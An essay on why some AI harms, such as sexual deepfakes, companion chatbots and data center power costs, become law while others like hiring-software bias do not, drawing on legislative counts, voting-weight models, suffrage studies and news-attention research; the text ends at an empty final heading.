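# Whose Harms Move AI Policy: Votes, Attention, Organised Interests and People Without a Political Voice

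## Which AI harms have become law and which have not

AI policy consists of the statutes, regulations and court rulings through which governments respond to the effects of artificial intelligence on people. In the United States, most of it comes from state legislatures, which have passed several hundred AI laws since 2024. The best-known federal statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, is narrow. It requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent.

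AI laws cover some harms far more than others. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, sorts the harms into six kinds: false and misleading content, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats, and psychological harm. According to the primer, nearly every state now prohibits sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images of a real person made with AI without that person's consent, and more than half restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material. The most prominent law against bias was Colorado's 2024 statute, which legislators replaced with a weaker one before it took effect. The primer's example of a law on economic harm is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which gives performers rights over AI imitations of their voices, but workers whose jobs are automated mostly have no law to invoke.

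The number of people a harm affects poorly predicts whether legislatures will act on it. Automated screening can affect anyone who applies for a job, a loan or a flat, yet broad rules on it have failed in state after state. Legislatures have passed laws within a year or two against some harms that affect far fewer people.

### From an injury to a law

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking with a companion chatbot, a chatbot designed for ongoing personal conversation, for example as a friend or romantic partner. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the service, Character.AI, and the national press covered the case that week. In January 2025 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced a bill on companion chatbots. The legislature passed it and the governor signed it in October 2025,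 about a year after the news coverage and twenty months after the death. Since January 2026, people injured by a violation of the law have been able to sue.

A hypothetical but ordinary case for comparison is a 55-year-old woman whose job applications a screening program ranks near the bottom because of her age.

Garcia had her son's phone as evidence, but the applicant has only a form rejection and no hint that software ranked her, so for her the sequence usually never starts. Some states have tried to fix this. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a review for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, found eight enacted laws and regulations that require companies or professionals to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or are subject to its decisions.

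Once a harm is noticed, someone must also be able to act on it. Political voice is the means by which a group makes lawmakers answer for what happens to it, such as votes, lawsuits, lobbying and news coverage. A fourteen-year-old has almost none, but the boy's mother had it and became his proxy. A proxy is a person or body with political voice who acts for people who lack it. The applicant has more political voice than the boy because she can vote and sue on her own account, but this does little for her if she does not know what to complain about.

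Even if she found out, her one rejection would not prove that the program treats older people worse. To show that, she would need the results of thousands of other applicants, which the employer and the software vendor hold. Experts would still disagree about what counts as unfair; Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another. She is a statistical victim, someone whose harm shows up only in totals or probabilities. An analyst might establish that older applicants lose a certain share of interviews without establishing that she was one of those who lost out. Sewell Setzer, by contrast, was an identifiable victim, a known person whose family could trace his harm to a cause and make a specific claim, which the company contested.

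Reporters can do much more with an identifiable victim than with a statistical disparity. A mother, a photograph and a transcript make a memorable story, while a difference in interview rates gets a paragraph in the business pages. News coverage raises an issue's salience, which is how much attention the public gives it and how far it affects their votes. Worrying about an issue doesn't necessarily make it salient, since plenty of people tell pollsters that AI frightens them but vote based on food prices.

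Legal duties for chatbots are fairly easy to draft. A law can require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to keep a procedure for users who mention suicide. For algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated decision treats a protected group worse, Colorado's drafters had to define high-risk systems, require "reasonable care", and demand risk programmes and impact assessments, and each of these terms gave somebody a reason to object.

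A few firms that sell or use hiring software have a concentrated interest in an AI discrimination bill. They know they stand to lose real money under it, and they can pay people to say so at the hearing. Job applicants have a diffuse interest. There are very many of them, each with a small and uncertain stake, and nobody is organised to represent them. Most bills fail anyway. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a public tracker run by a firm that follows bills for hundreds of clients, reports that on average under 15 percent of state bills become law. Virginia's legislature passed a discrimination bill similar to Colorado's, but the governor vetoed it. Arizona's governor also vetoed a chatbot bill in 2026.

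People can remain unprotected from a harm even after a law against it passes. Federal judges have blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on election deepfakes because their broad wording threatened parody and satire, which the First Amendment protects. And if only the state attorney general can enforce a law, it does nothing for a person whose complaint the attorney general has no time to pursue.

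For some people the sequence never begins. A prisoner may have no reporter to call, a person abroad has no vote in the state where the developer is based, and people not yet born cannot notice harm. A group's political weight is how much its interests count when lawmakers decide. It depends partly on the group's own votes and organisation and partly on whether others care enough to act on its behalf.

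### What the states have enacted

The fullest breakdown by subject is for 2025. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 136 laws out of 1,136 bills as of late November. Sixty-five of the laws dealt with deepfakes. Nineteen applied only to public bodies, such as a California law that requires police forces to disclose when AI has written a report. Twenty-six imposed no duties and did things like set up a study committee or allow tests of self-driving vehicles. The remaining 26 placed duties on private developers, which build AI systems, or deployers, which use them on or for other people.

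Most of those 26 laws are narrow. Fifteen apply to deployers in one trade or setting, including health insurers that use software to review claims, landlords who set rents with shared pricing programs, and food delivery platforms. Six concern chatbots that pose as health professionals or act as companions. The other five are broad and include California's law on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. By the end of the year the totals had risen slightly, but the proportions had barely changed. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, with 67 on deepfakes and 28 that bind private companies.

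Bills on some subjects were also much more likely to become law than others. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) found that 68 of 301 deepfake bills (23 percent) had become law, compared with 9 of 83 bills on AI in health care (11 percent). Broad bills on high-stakes automated decisions did worst. Of the about two dozen that Gluck and colleagues counted, nineteen never got past introduction, and no state enacted a new stand-alone framework of that kind.

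The subjects of state AI laws shifted in 2026, but the shift did not help applicants. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs, counted 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws by 1 July. Companion chatbots were the most active subject, with 14 laws from more than 100 bills. In 2025 only two states, both under Democratic control, had passed such laws. In 2026 eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed them. At least six states restricted health insurers' use of AI, and several limited pricing software that adjusts what each customer pays.

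The data center laws are the clearest break with the past, because for fifteen years states had passed little legislation on data centers except tax breaks. In 2026 Oklahoma ordered electricity companies to make large users such as data centers pay the costs they cause, Idaho limited where data centers may buy cooling water, and Washington and Maine cut back tax exemptions. The harms these laws address come from building AI rather than using it, and they affect people who live near the site and pay the local electricity bill.

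Over the same months, Brennen saw the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report, writes that legislators across the country backed away from broad bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, and returned with targeted ones. New York's Senate still passed a bill on the old Colorado model and sent it to the Assembly in June, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by a group that lobbies for startups. Virginia, after its veto, enacted only a law that orders a study. California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, noted in mid-September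 that no other state had such a ban and that the governor had yet to decide on the bill.

By October 2026, only three states (California, New York and Illinois) had frontier model laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

One rival explanation for the 2026 pattern is the order against state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. It exempted child safety and data centers, the same subjects that then flourished. Brennen thinks both would have drawn attention anyway, but that the exemption may have reduced the order's chilling effect on them.

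The latest total for the whole of 2026, from the National Conference of State Legislatures (the legislatures' own association), is 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted. *AI Regulation in 2026*, a review dated 25 November, cites these figures (Niparko, 2026). CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, reported on 1 December that nearly every state with a session that year had introduced AI legislation.

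### Why the counts mislead

The only like-for-like comparison available suggests that AI lawmaking fell. The New York University centre counted 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025 and 109 by the same date in 2026. The figure of 280 is nearly double MultiState's 144 for 2025, but the two organisations count different things, so lawmaking almost certainly did not double in a year.

Even for a single finished year, the totals range from about 19 to 159. The Transparency Coalition (2025), which campaigns for AI disclosure rules, and *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) also give counts for 2025.

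| Who counted | AI laws enacted in 2025 | What went into the count |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen | 159, plus 37 on data centers | Full year, data centers listed separately |
| MultiState | 144 of 1,208 bills | Full year; includes study committees, budget items, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | Roughly 100, in 38 states | Drawn from more than 1,000 bills |
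| Transparency Coalition | 73, in 27 states | Up to late October, from nearly 600 bills |
| Gluck and colleagues | About 19 of 210 bills | Up to October; bills likely to affect companies; leaves out criminal law, elections, housing and public education |

The subjects a tracker covers determine which harm appears to get the most legislation. Engine found that chatbots far outpaced every other category in 2026. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm, found that health care was the most active arena, but its tracker covers only three fields, which do not include chatbots. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) omits deepfakes, elections, insurance and government use, since its readers are companies that want to know their own obligations. Applying the same exclusions to 2025 would remove the largest group of laws.

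Categories also overlap. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that stops AI from providing therapy. MultiState files it with laws on chatbots that pose as health professionals, while Gluck and colleagues file it under health care. Curl and Rozenshtein note that software that charges customers different prices can be a privacy harm, an economic harm and a bias harm at once. A single law can also span several categories. One Connecticut act of 2026 covers frontier developers, chatbots, youth safety and a scheme for testing AI products under lighter rules, and a tracker may record it as one law. Totals also depend on what is counted. For Colorado alone, CAID (2026) lists 108 AI-related bills, 38 "core" AI bills and 13 core AI laws since 2021.

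For most purposes, the most precise estimate the counts support is between 11 and 14 new chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. Brennen counts 14 by July, and Engine counts at least a dozen. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, listed 16 enacted laws in August, but five of those date from 2025, which leaves 11. Their list includes only bills that explicitly define or cover chatbots. It omits a Tennessee law, counted by Engine, that makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to do certain things, such as provide emotional support. The number of bills also kept rising after most sessions had ended. The August version listed 98 bills in 34 states, and by November the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed about 126 in 37.

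A deeper problem is that each law counts as one, whatever it does. Most of the 2025 deepfake laws punish the person who makes or spreads the image, or let the victim sue that person. These laws may matter a great deal to victims, but they impose no duties on the developer of the image generator. MultiState notes that a small share do bind websites, including a Texas law that requires sites and apps to take down sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. California has also made services liable if they knowingly keep a deepfake pornography operation running. Companies have little reason to oppose the other bills, which probably explains part of the 23 percent success rate. Lawmakers can use these bills to act on AI without provoking opposition. A requirement to test hiring software for bias adds the same amount to the total, but it antagonizes large employers in the state.

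Worse, a count of enacted laws rises even when a new law weakens an earlier one, as happened when Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a lighter one. Brennen and Engine both described the change as a scaling back, while Epstein Becker Green lists the replacement among the most significant employment AI laws of the year. Both descriptions are defensible, since the new act is lighter but still imposes duties on employers.

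Finally, the success rate of bills leaves out harms that never reached a bill. The applicant's case counts as a failure only if a legislator wrote a bill that covered it. If nobody noticed the harm, or nobody with political voice took it up, it is missing from the counts of both laws and bills. Counts of laws are therefore decent evidence about what happens late in the sequence, in committee rooms and governors' offices, but weak evidence about the early steps, where the people with the least voice are most likely to drop out.

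### The European Union, China and Brazil

A tracker that applied the American method to the European Union would record one law for 2024. That law, the AI Act, covers much of what American legislatures have declined to regulate. Providers of systems that screen job applicants, score credit or help officials decide on benefits, policing and asylum must manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. The act also bans a few practices, including social scoring. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, as an extension of product safety law. The campaign for it did not centre on a single victim. The Union amended the act in 2026, but its existence counts against any account in which law has to start from an injury to an identifiable person.

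China has no competitive national elections, so its rules cannot be a response to voters in the American sense. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, writes most of them. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms protect minors, older users and couriers whose routes and pay are set by an algorithm. The clause on couriers followed a widely read magazine investigation in September 2020 into delivery riders who broke traffic laws to meet an app's deadlines. News attention evidently influences officials there too. Rules in force since January 2023 require services that edit a person's face or voice to get that person's consent. These rules bind companies and largely do not restrict the state's own surveillance.

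Brazil looks more like the American states. A senator introduced a general AI bill in 2023, with rights for people subject to automated decisions and duties graded by risk. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, a short law of April 2025 raised the penalty for psychological violence against women when the abuser uses AI to alter the victim's image or voice. A bill on children's safety online had been in Congress since 2022. In August 2025, a YouTuber known as Felca posted a video about the sexual exploitation of children on social media. Tens of millions of people watched it, and both houses passed the bill by the end of the month.

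## How votes turn into protection

Elected politicians have a reason to protect people whose votes depend on it. Political economists gauge the strength of that reason with the probabilistic voting model, whose best-known form Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull published in 1987. Voters in the model care about policy, but they also have party loyalties and personal likes that candidates cannot observe. A candidate therefore cannot know how a particular person will vote, and can only estimate how many votes a promise would win or lose in each group.

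### The votes behind a harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that a candidate promises to stop a new data center from pushing up electricity bills, and that the promise is worth $100 a year to each nearby voter. Suppose also that these voters' party loyalties, measured in dollars, are spread evenly from $500 a year in favour of her party to $500 a year in favour of her rival's. The promise wins over the voters who lean towards the rival by less than $100, a tenth of the total. It would win over more voters if the saving were bigger or party loyalties were weaker. If loyalties ranged up to $1,000 in each direction, the same promise would win over only one voter in twenty.

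That tenth is the share of voters who would switch over the harm. The rest of a group's political weight is mostly a matter of counting heads:

political weight = (N × e × t × s) + (V × c)

N is the number of people in the group, e is the share of them who are eligible to vote, t is the share of those who turn out, and s is the share of those voters who would switch their vote. V is the number of active voters outside the group, and c is the share of them who would switch because they care about the group. The second bracket is the electoral weight the group gets from other people.

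In another invented example, 100,000 people live near a proposed data center. If 80 percent can vote, half of those do, and 10 percent of those voters would switch their vote over it, that makes 4,000 votes. This ignores any outsiders who would switch on the residents' behalf. Another 100,000 people suffer some other harm from AI, and none of them can vote. If 0.1 percent of the state's 1 million active voters would switch on their behalf, that makes 1,000 votes. Even if the second group suffered ten times as badly as the first, its total would not rise unless outsiders heard about it and were moved by it. To match the residents, the group would need 4 in every 1,000 outside voters to switch instead of 1.

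Promising protection also loses votes. If a rule would lose the candidate 2,500 votes among people who want the construction jobs or the tax revenue, promising it to the residents leaves her 1,500 votes ahead, while a rule for the second group that lost her as many votes would leave her 1,500 behind. Campaign money and lobbying also change this calculation.

The terms in the first bracket are multiplied together, so if any of them is zero, the group's own votes contribute nothing. For job applicants who never learn that software rejected them, s is zero.

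Both candidates can make this calculation, so the model predicts that both will make the promise, and protection can come without any change in who governs. Theorists' models differ on whether a politician does better to reward loyal supporters or to court waverers, but in all of them, as Cascio and Washington (2012) point out in *Valuing the Vote*, a politician gains more by directing benefits to people who have the vote than to people who do not.

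### What happened when groups gained the vote

Researchers can test that last prediction by studying changes in who could vote. American women gained the vote at different times in different states before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationally in 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) uses these staggered dates to compare states before and after the change. Legislators' behaviour shifted immediately after the suffrage laws, and local spending on public health rose suddenly and substantially, paying for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide.

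In the suffrage states, child deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene prevents. If a general rise in living standards had explained this, deaths from other causes should have fallen too. The children could not vote, so their mothers acted as their proxies.

*Municipal Housekeeping*, a study of school budgets, attributes up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to women's suffrage. But in the South, where most Black residents still could not vote, white schools gained far more from suffrage than Black ones, which widened the racial gap in spending. White women's new votes evidently did little for Black children, even though both groups of mothers presumably wanted better-funded schools.

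The Voting Rights Act of 1965 removed much of that barrier. It abolished the literacy tests that seven southern states had required for registration, which officials enforced mainly against Black applicants. Just before the act, fewer than 8 percent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered; by 1967, more than half of Black adults were registered in every southern state. Four other southern states (Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas) had a similar history of slavery and disenfranchisement but no literacy test. Cascio and Washington compared how much money state governments sent to each county in the two groups of states between 1957 and 1982.

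They found that the average county in a literacy-test state gained 12.4 percent more in transfers per person than a county with the same Black population share elsewhere in the South. Each additional ten percentage points of Black population raised transfers by about 5 percent, and transfers rose roughly in proportion to turnout. Trends in the two sets of counties had been similar before 1965, which makes it harder to attribute the change to something else. Most Black officials won their seats about two decades later, so the money came from white politicians, either the same ones or others much like them, who were responding to different voters. The published version of the paper put the gain higher, at 16.4 percent, according to a summary in Salon (2015).

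Nearly three quarters of state transfers in the South went to education. Cascio and Washington acknowledge that county figures cannot show whether the extra money reached Black pupils in particular, but the timing suggests that some did.

Brazil changed the ballot rather than the law. Until the 1990s voters had to write down a candidate's name or number. A voter in São Paulo state in 1998 had to choose one state legislator from 1,265 candidates, and nearly a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials threw out many blank and spoiled ballots. The government then introduced voting machines that had a telephone-style keypad and showed the candidate's photograph before the voter confirmed the choice. It did not have enough machines for everyone in 1998, so in most states only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them.

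Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, first compared municipalities just above that cutoff with those just below it. The machines cut discarded votes by more than 10 percent of turnout, with larger effects where more people were illiterate. He then compared health spending across states. States with many large municipalities got most of their machines in 1998, and the other states caught up in 2002, when the whole country voted electronically. Health spending rose faster in the first group after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002, as it should have if the machines mattered. Any other cause of this pattern would also have had to reverse direction between the two periods.

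Fujiwara estimates that counting the votes of roughly a tenth of the electorate raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points, an increase of about a third over the average share. Poorer Brazilians depend on the public system, while richer ones often pay for private care. Low-weight births fell by half a percentage point among mothers who had not finished primary school and did not fall among other mothers. The less educated mothers also made more prenatal visits, but that estimate has a wide margin of error because there are only 27 states.

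However, *Free or fair elections?* (2020) found that giving more effective votes to poorer people does not necessarily raise public spending. The machines stopped officials from adding votes during the count, but they also increased the incentive to have people vote twice, and registration rose suspiciously in the municipalities that used them. Fake votes can cancel real ones, which weakens accountability. Fujiwara found almost no effect on municipal budgets, and he describes the international evidence as mixed. Some cross-country comparisons find that democracies spend more than autocracies, and others find no difference in policy.

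Sweden, which let foreign residents vote in local elections from 1976, is the closest precedent for people who live under a government without being its citizens. Because the reform applied to every municipality at once, a comparison avoids the bias that could arise if places already friendlier to foreigners chose to enfranchise them. Vernby (2013), in *Inclusion and Public Policy*, found that where non-citizens were more than a negligible share of the electorate, spending on education and on social and family services then rose substantially, by as much as 6 percent. Non-citizens there still vote at considerably lower rates than citizens, so the formula would give them less weight.

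More recent work suggests that protection can also depend on who holds office, which the formula leaves out. Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020), in *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, followed 3,167 Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2015. Deaths among children under five declined more where voters elected a woman as mayor, and where women held at least a fifth of the seats in the state legislature and the federal lower house. The women in this study were officials, not newly enfranchised voters, so their own priorities may have mattered as well as the votes they needed. The study's design is weaker than the others, because places that elect women may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

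Studies within single countries mostly find that public money moves towards people when their votes start to count, though the amounts are much less certain. All of this evidence concerns spending rather than regulation. Cascio and Washington note that a politician can give roads and schools to several groups at once, but on a bill she has to take one side and disappoint the other. This difference matters for AI because a bill that requires testing of hiring software, or bans building something, forces her to choose a side.

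### Data centers

Data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are the AI issue where the people harmed are most clearly voters who know they are harmed. People complain about noise, water use and the loss of farmland, but most often about their electricity bills, which are a monthly reminder of the harm. A utility that builds power lines and plants for a new customer normally recovers the cost from all its customers, at rates that a state regulator approves. If a data center then uses less power than it forecast, or never opens, households can end up paying for equipment that nobody needed.

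States began to rewrite these rules in 2025. Oregon told its regulator to put users of more than 20 megawatts in a separate class, with long contracts, so that their costs stay off other customers' bills. Texas required new users of 75 megawatts or more to contribute to the cost of connecting them, and let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP that makes new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to twelve years. Oklahoma's 2026 law on large users is similar. Laws like these protect a very large number of voters with little political risk, since the projects still go ahead and bring construction jobs.

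Stopping data center construction is harder, as we would expect from the model. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a brief for state and local officials, sets out supporters' arguments that the industry brings growth, jobs and a larger tax base. By June 2026, lawmakers in more than ten states had introduced bills to limit or pause construction, and Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a temporary national ban (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause (Brown, 2026, *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*). It lasts a year and applies to sites of at least 50 megawatts (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*).

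After the Maine veto, campaigners in many places went directly to voters, MultiState found. Port Washington, a Wisconsin town of about 12,000 people, had apparently held the country's first municipal vote on data centres in April (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*). Its residents voted to require their approval for future tax incentives. By 11 August, voters had decided four local measures in all, and a majority favoured tighter limits each time (Ballotpedia, 2026). In Ohio, a citizens' group set out to put a statewide ban on sites of 25 megawatts or more to the vote, which required about 413,000 valid signatures by 1 July (Ohio State University Farm Office). The measures Ohioans voted on in November were local.

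CNBC counted 41 local data center measures in ten states on 3 November, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry lost 40 of them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at thirteen. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Granville, Urbana, Piqua and two other Ohio communities approved outright bans, and Sunbury and three others banned sites above 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

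Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters went against the industry, according to Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, and several of the Ohio bans passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. Citizens' petitions had started more than half of the measures, so these votes took place where opponents had already organised, and towns that wanted a data center had little reason to hold one. Opposition is not confined to those towns, though. In a Gallup survey cited in The McDowell News' *Data center politics*, about 71 percent of adults opposed having a data center built in their area. Some of the measures, including ones in Illinois and New Jersey, were only advisory and could not block construction.

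The parties' behaviour before the election is better evidence about the model than the results are. Democrats took up the issue first in many races. In Texas, James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, called for an end to a sales tax exemption for data centers with a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat with a campaign built largely around the issue. Republicans had mostly backed the industry, but by June they were raising concerns as their own supporters grew angry. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, changed course and issued new directives, but still lost. The shift was incomplete. Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that President Trump was still defending the industry in late August. Even so, candidates in both parties moved towards the residents' position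 before the November vote, roughly as the model predicts, although groups funded by the AI industry were spending millions on the races.

Georgia voters elect the five members of the state's Public Service Commission, which approves electricity rates. Democrats took two seats in special elections in 2025, in which data centers and power bills were the main issues. They took a third on 3 November 2026, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996.

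*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, offers an explanation for this sort of result. They argue that when a governor appoints the utility regulators, electricity prices are only a small part of what voters judge the governor on, so the utilities' interests can win out. When voters elect the regulators, they judge them almost entirely on prices. In the paper's data on American states, policy was friendlier to consumers where regulators were elected.

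### Why the mechanism often fails

The same reasoning explains why widespread anger about a harm often fails to change policy. A voter has one vote for a legislator, and that vote has to reflect their views on every issue. Ruddock, who welcomes the November results, concedes that statewide and national races are rarely decided by one issue. Voters that week were also thinking about the price of groceries, corruption in the Trump administration and violence by immigration officers. Seven in ten people can dislike data centers while only one in a hundred would change their choice of senator over them, and only the one in a hundred enters the formula. Brown's victory in Ohio therefore doesn't show how many votes the issue moved.

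A ballot measure removes the problem by putting a single issue to voters, so the share who would switch their vote over it is, in effect, the share who object. This gives data center harms an advantage over nearly every other AI harm, for reasons unrelated to how serious they are. A town controls its own land, so its residents can vote on whether a building goes up there. They have no comparable power over a hiring program or a chatbot that a company in another state runs. Only 23 states let citizens put a statewide measure on the ballot, by MultiState's count.

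Bundling can also lead people to support a remedy that doesn't address their grievance. Brookings describes data centers as a convenient stand-in for larger arguments about the economy's future. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat, linked them to the cost of living. Some of the people who voted to keep a data center out of town were probably worried about their jobs or about AI in general. The ban gives them a quieter neighbourhood and cheaper power, but it doesn't help workers who are replaced by software.

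A switched vote matters a lot to a politician in a close race and very little to one in a safe seat, a difference the simple formula leaves out. The people who live closest to a site may also have fewer votes to switch. Suppose a second neighbourhood of 100,000 people has the same noise and fumes as the first but is poorer. Only 60 percent of its residents can vote, because more of them are children or non-citizens, and 30 percent of those eligible turn out. If the same 10 percent of voters would switch, they come to 1,800 votes instead of 4,000.

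Mahoney reports that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, and quotes an organiser with Black Voters Matter who thinks companies choose such places deliberately. Possible reasons for the pattern include low political weight, cheap land, old industrial zoning and existing power lines. These tend to occur in the same neighbourhoods, so the pattern alone cannot show which of them explain it. Much of the present movement began in Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Tennessee is not among the ten states that Mahoney lists as voting in November.

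Local victories may make matters worse for towns where fewer people vote or nobody has the time to run a petition. A ban in Granville does not reduce the demand for computing, so the developer looks for another site, and the cheapest one left may be in such a town. A statewide pause like New York's prevents this for large sites within the state, but the company can still build across the border.

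## How news and public attention select harms

The formula for political weight includes the share of a group's own voters who would switch their vote over a harm and the share of outsiders who would. Both depend on what people have heard. People near a data center learn about its harm from their electricity bills. Most other AI harms reach voters through the news, if at all, so editors' choices affect which harms politicians have a reason to address.

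### From a story to a vote

Before a news story can lead to a law, readers have to connect the harm to somebody who could have prevented it, such as a company, a regulator or their own state senator. The senator then has to expect that some readers will remember the harm at the next election, and decide that taking the blame would be worse than acting. This process often stops early. For example, a parent who reads about a suicide involving a chatbot may blame the company but never learn which committee let a chatbot bill die.

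James Snyder and David Strömberg tested much of this sequence in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010). Some districts of the US House of Representatives match the area that a local newspaper serves. Others are split among several papers, none of which has much reason to cover the district's representative. Voters in the poorly matched districts were less likely to recall their representative's name. Those representatives testified at fewer hearings and broke with their party less often, and their areas received less federal money.

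### Disaster relief during the Olympics

It is hard to show that news coverage of an event changes policy, because the worst events attract both more reporters and more government action. Three political scientists estimated that each New York Times story about a foreign disaster was associated with more than half a million dollars in extra American relief, according to Marginal Revolution's *What determines foreign aid after a disaster?* (2005). They controlled for the size of the disaster, but no dataset includes every difference in severity, and officials sometimes alert reporters to places they already plan to help.

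In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) used the Olympic Games as an event that crowds disasters off the evening news but has no bearing on how much help the victims need. They also used a broader measure, the number of minutes the television networks gave to their top three stories each day. When a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson in October 1995, those stories filled sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour broadcast, and NBC reported nothing else.

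Their data cover 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. About one in ten appeared on the networks' evening news, and about one in five received help from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. The office can act only after the American ambassador or another senior official declares a disaster. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims got no American relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm in India had made the news, and the ambassador declared a disaster two days later.

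The same pattern held across the whole dataset. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to reach the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. A disaster in the busiest news period needed about six times as many deaths as one in the quietest to have an equal chance of relief.

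Disasters during the Games were no less severe, as far as the data show. Eisensee and Strömberg also dropped the summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had caused political disputes that might have distracted officials, and the effect on relief was equally strong. Other big stories are a less reliable test, since a national crisis occupies officials as well as reporters. Leaving out the busiest third of each year's news barely changed the estimated effect of coverage on relief, though the margin of error grew.

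On average, news coverage raised a disaster's chance of receiving relief by at most about 16 percentage points. Coverage did not change whether most disasters received relief. For borderline disasters, which the networks report only when there is little other news, the increase was around 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

The paper also estimates how many people must die in each kind of disaster for the networks to be as likely to cover it as a volcanic eruption that kills one person, if the country, date and number of people affected are the same.

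| Disaster | Share that reached the news | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

For similar disasters, one death in Europe drew as much coverage as 3 in South and Central America, 43 in Asia, 45 in Africa or 91 in the Pacific. These ratios are rough. The dataset has only 38 food shortages, and a typical error in the estimate for food shortages would change that figure about fivefold.

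The order of the table is still plausible, because an eruption happens on a particular date and produces spectacular pictures, while a famine builds up over months. Among AI harms, a teenager's suicide after months of talking with a chatbot is probably more like an eruption, and biased hiring software more like a famine, though nobody has estimated ratios like these for AI.

None of the disaster victims could vote in the United States, so their political weight there came entirely from other people's concern. News may have a smaller effect at home, where people have other sources of information, but Eisensee and Strömberg think the same mechanisms apply. They could not tell which mechanism linked news coverage to aid. Viewers may have lobbied for aid, or officials may have wanted credit for it. Officials may also have taken the coverage as a sign of what the public cared about, or the coverage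 itself may have made the public care.

They also found that the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same kind on another continent within the previous three days, the opposite of what would happen if journalists tired of a subject. If the same is true of AI, coverage of the first lawsuit over a chatbot makes coverage of the second more likely.

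### Quiet politics

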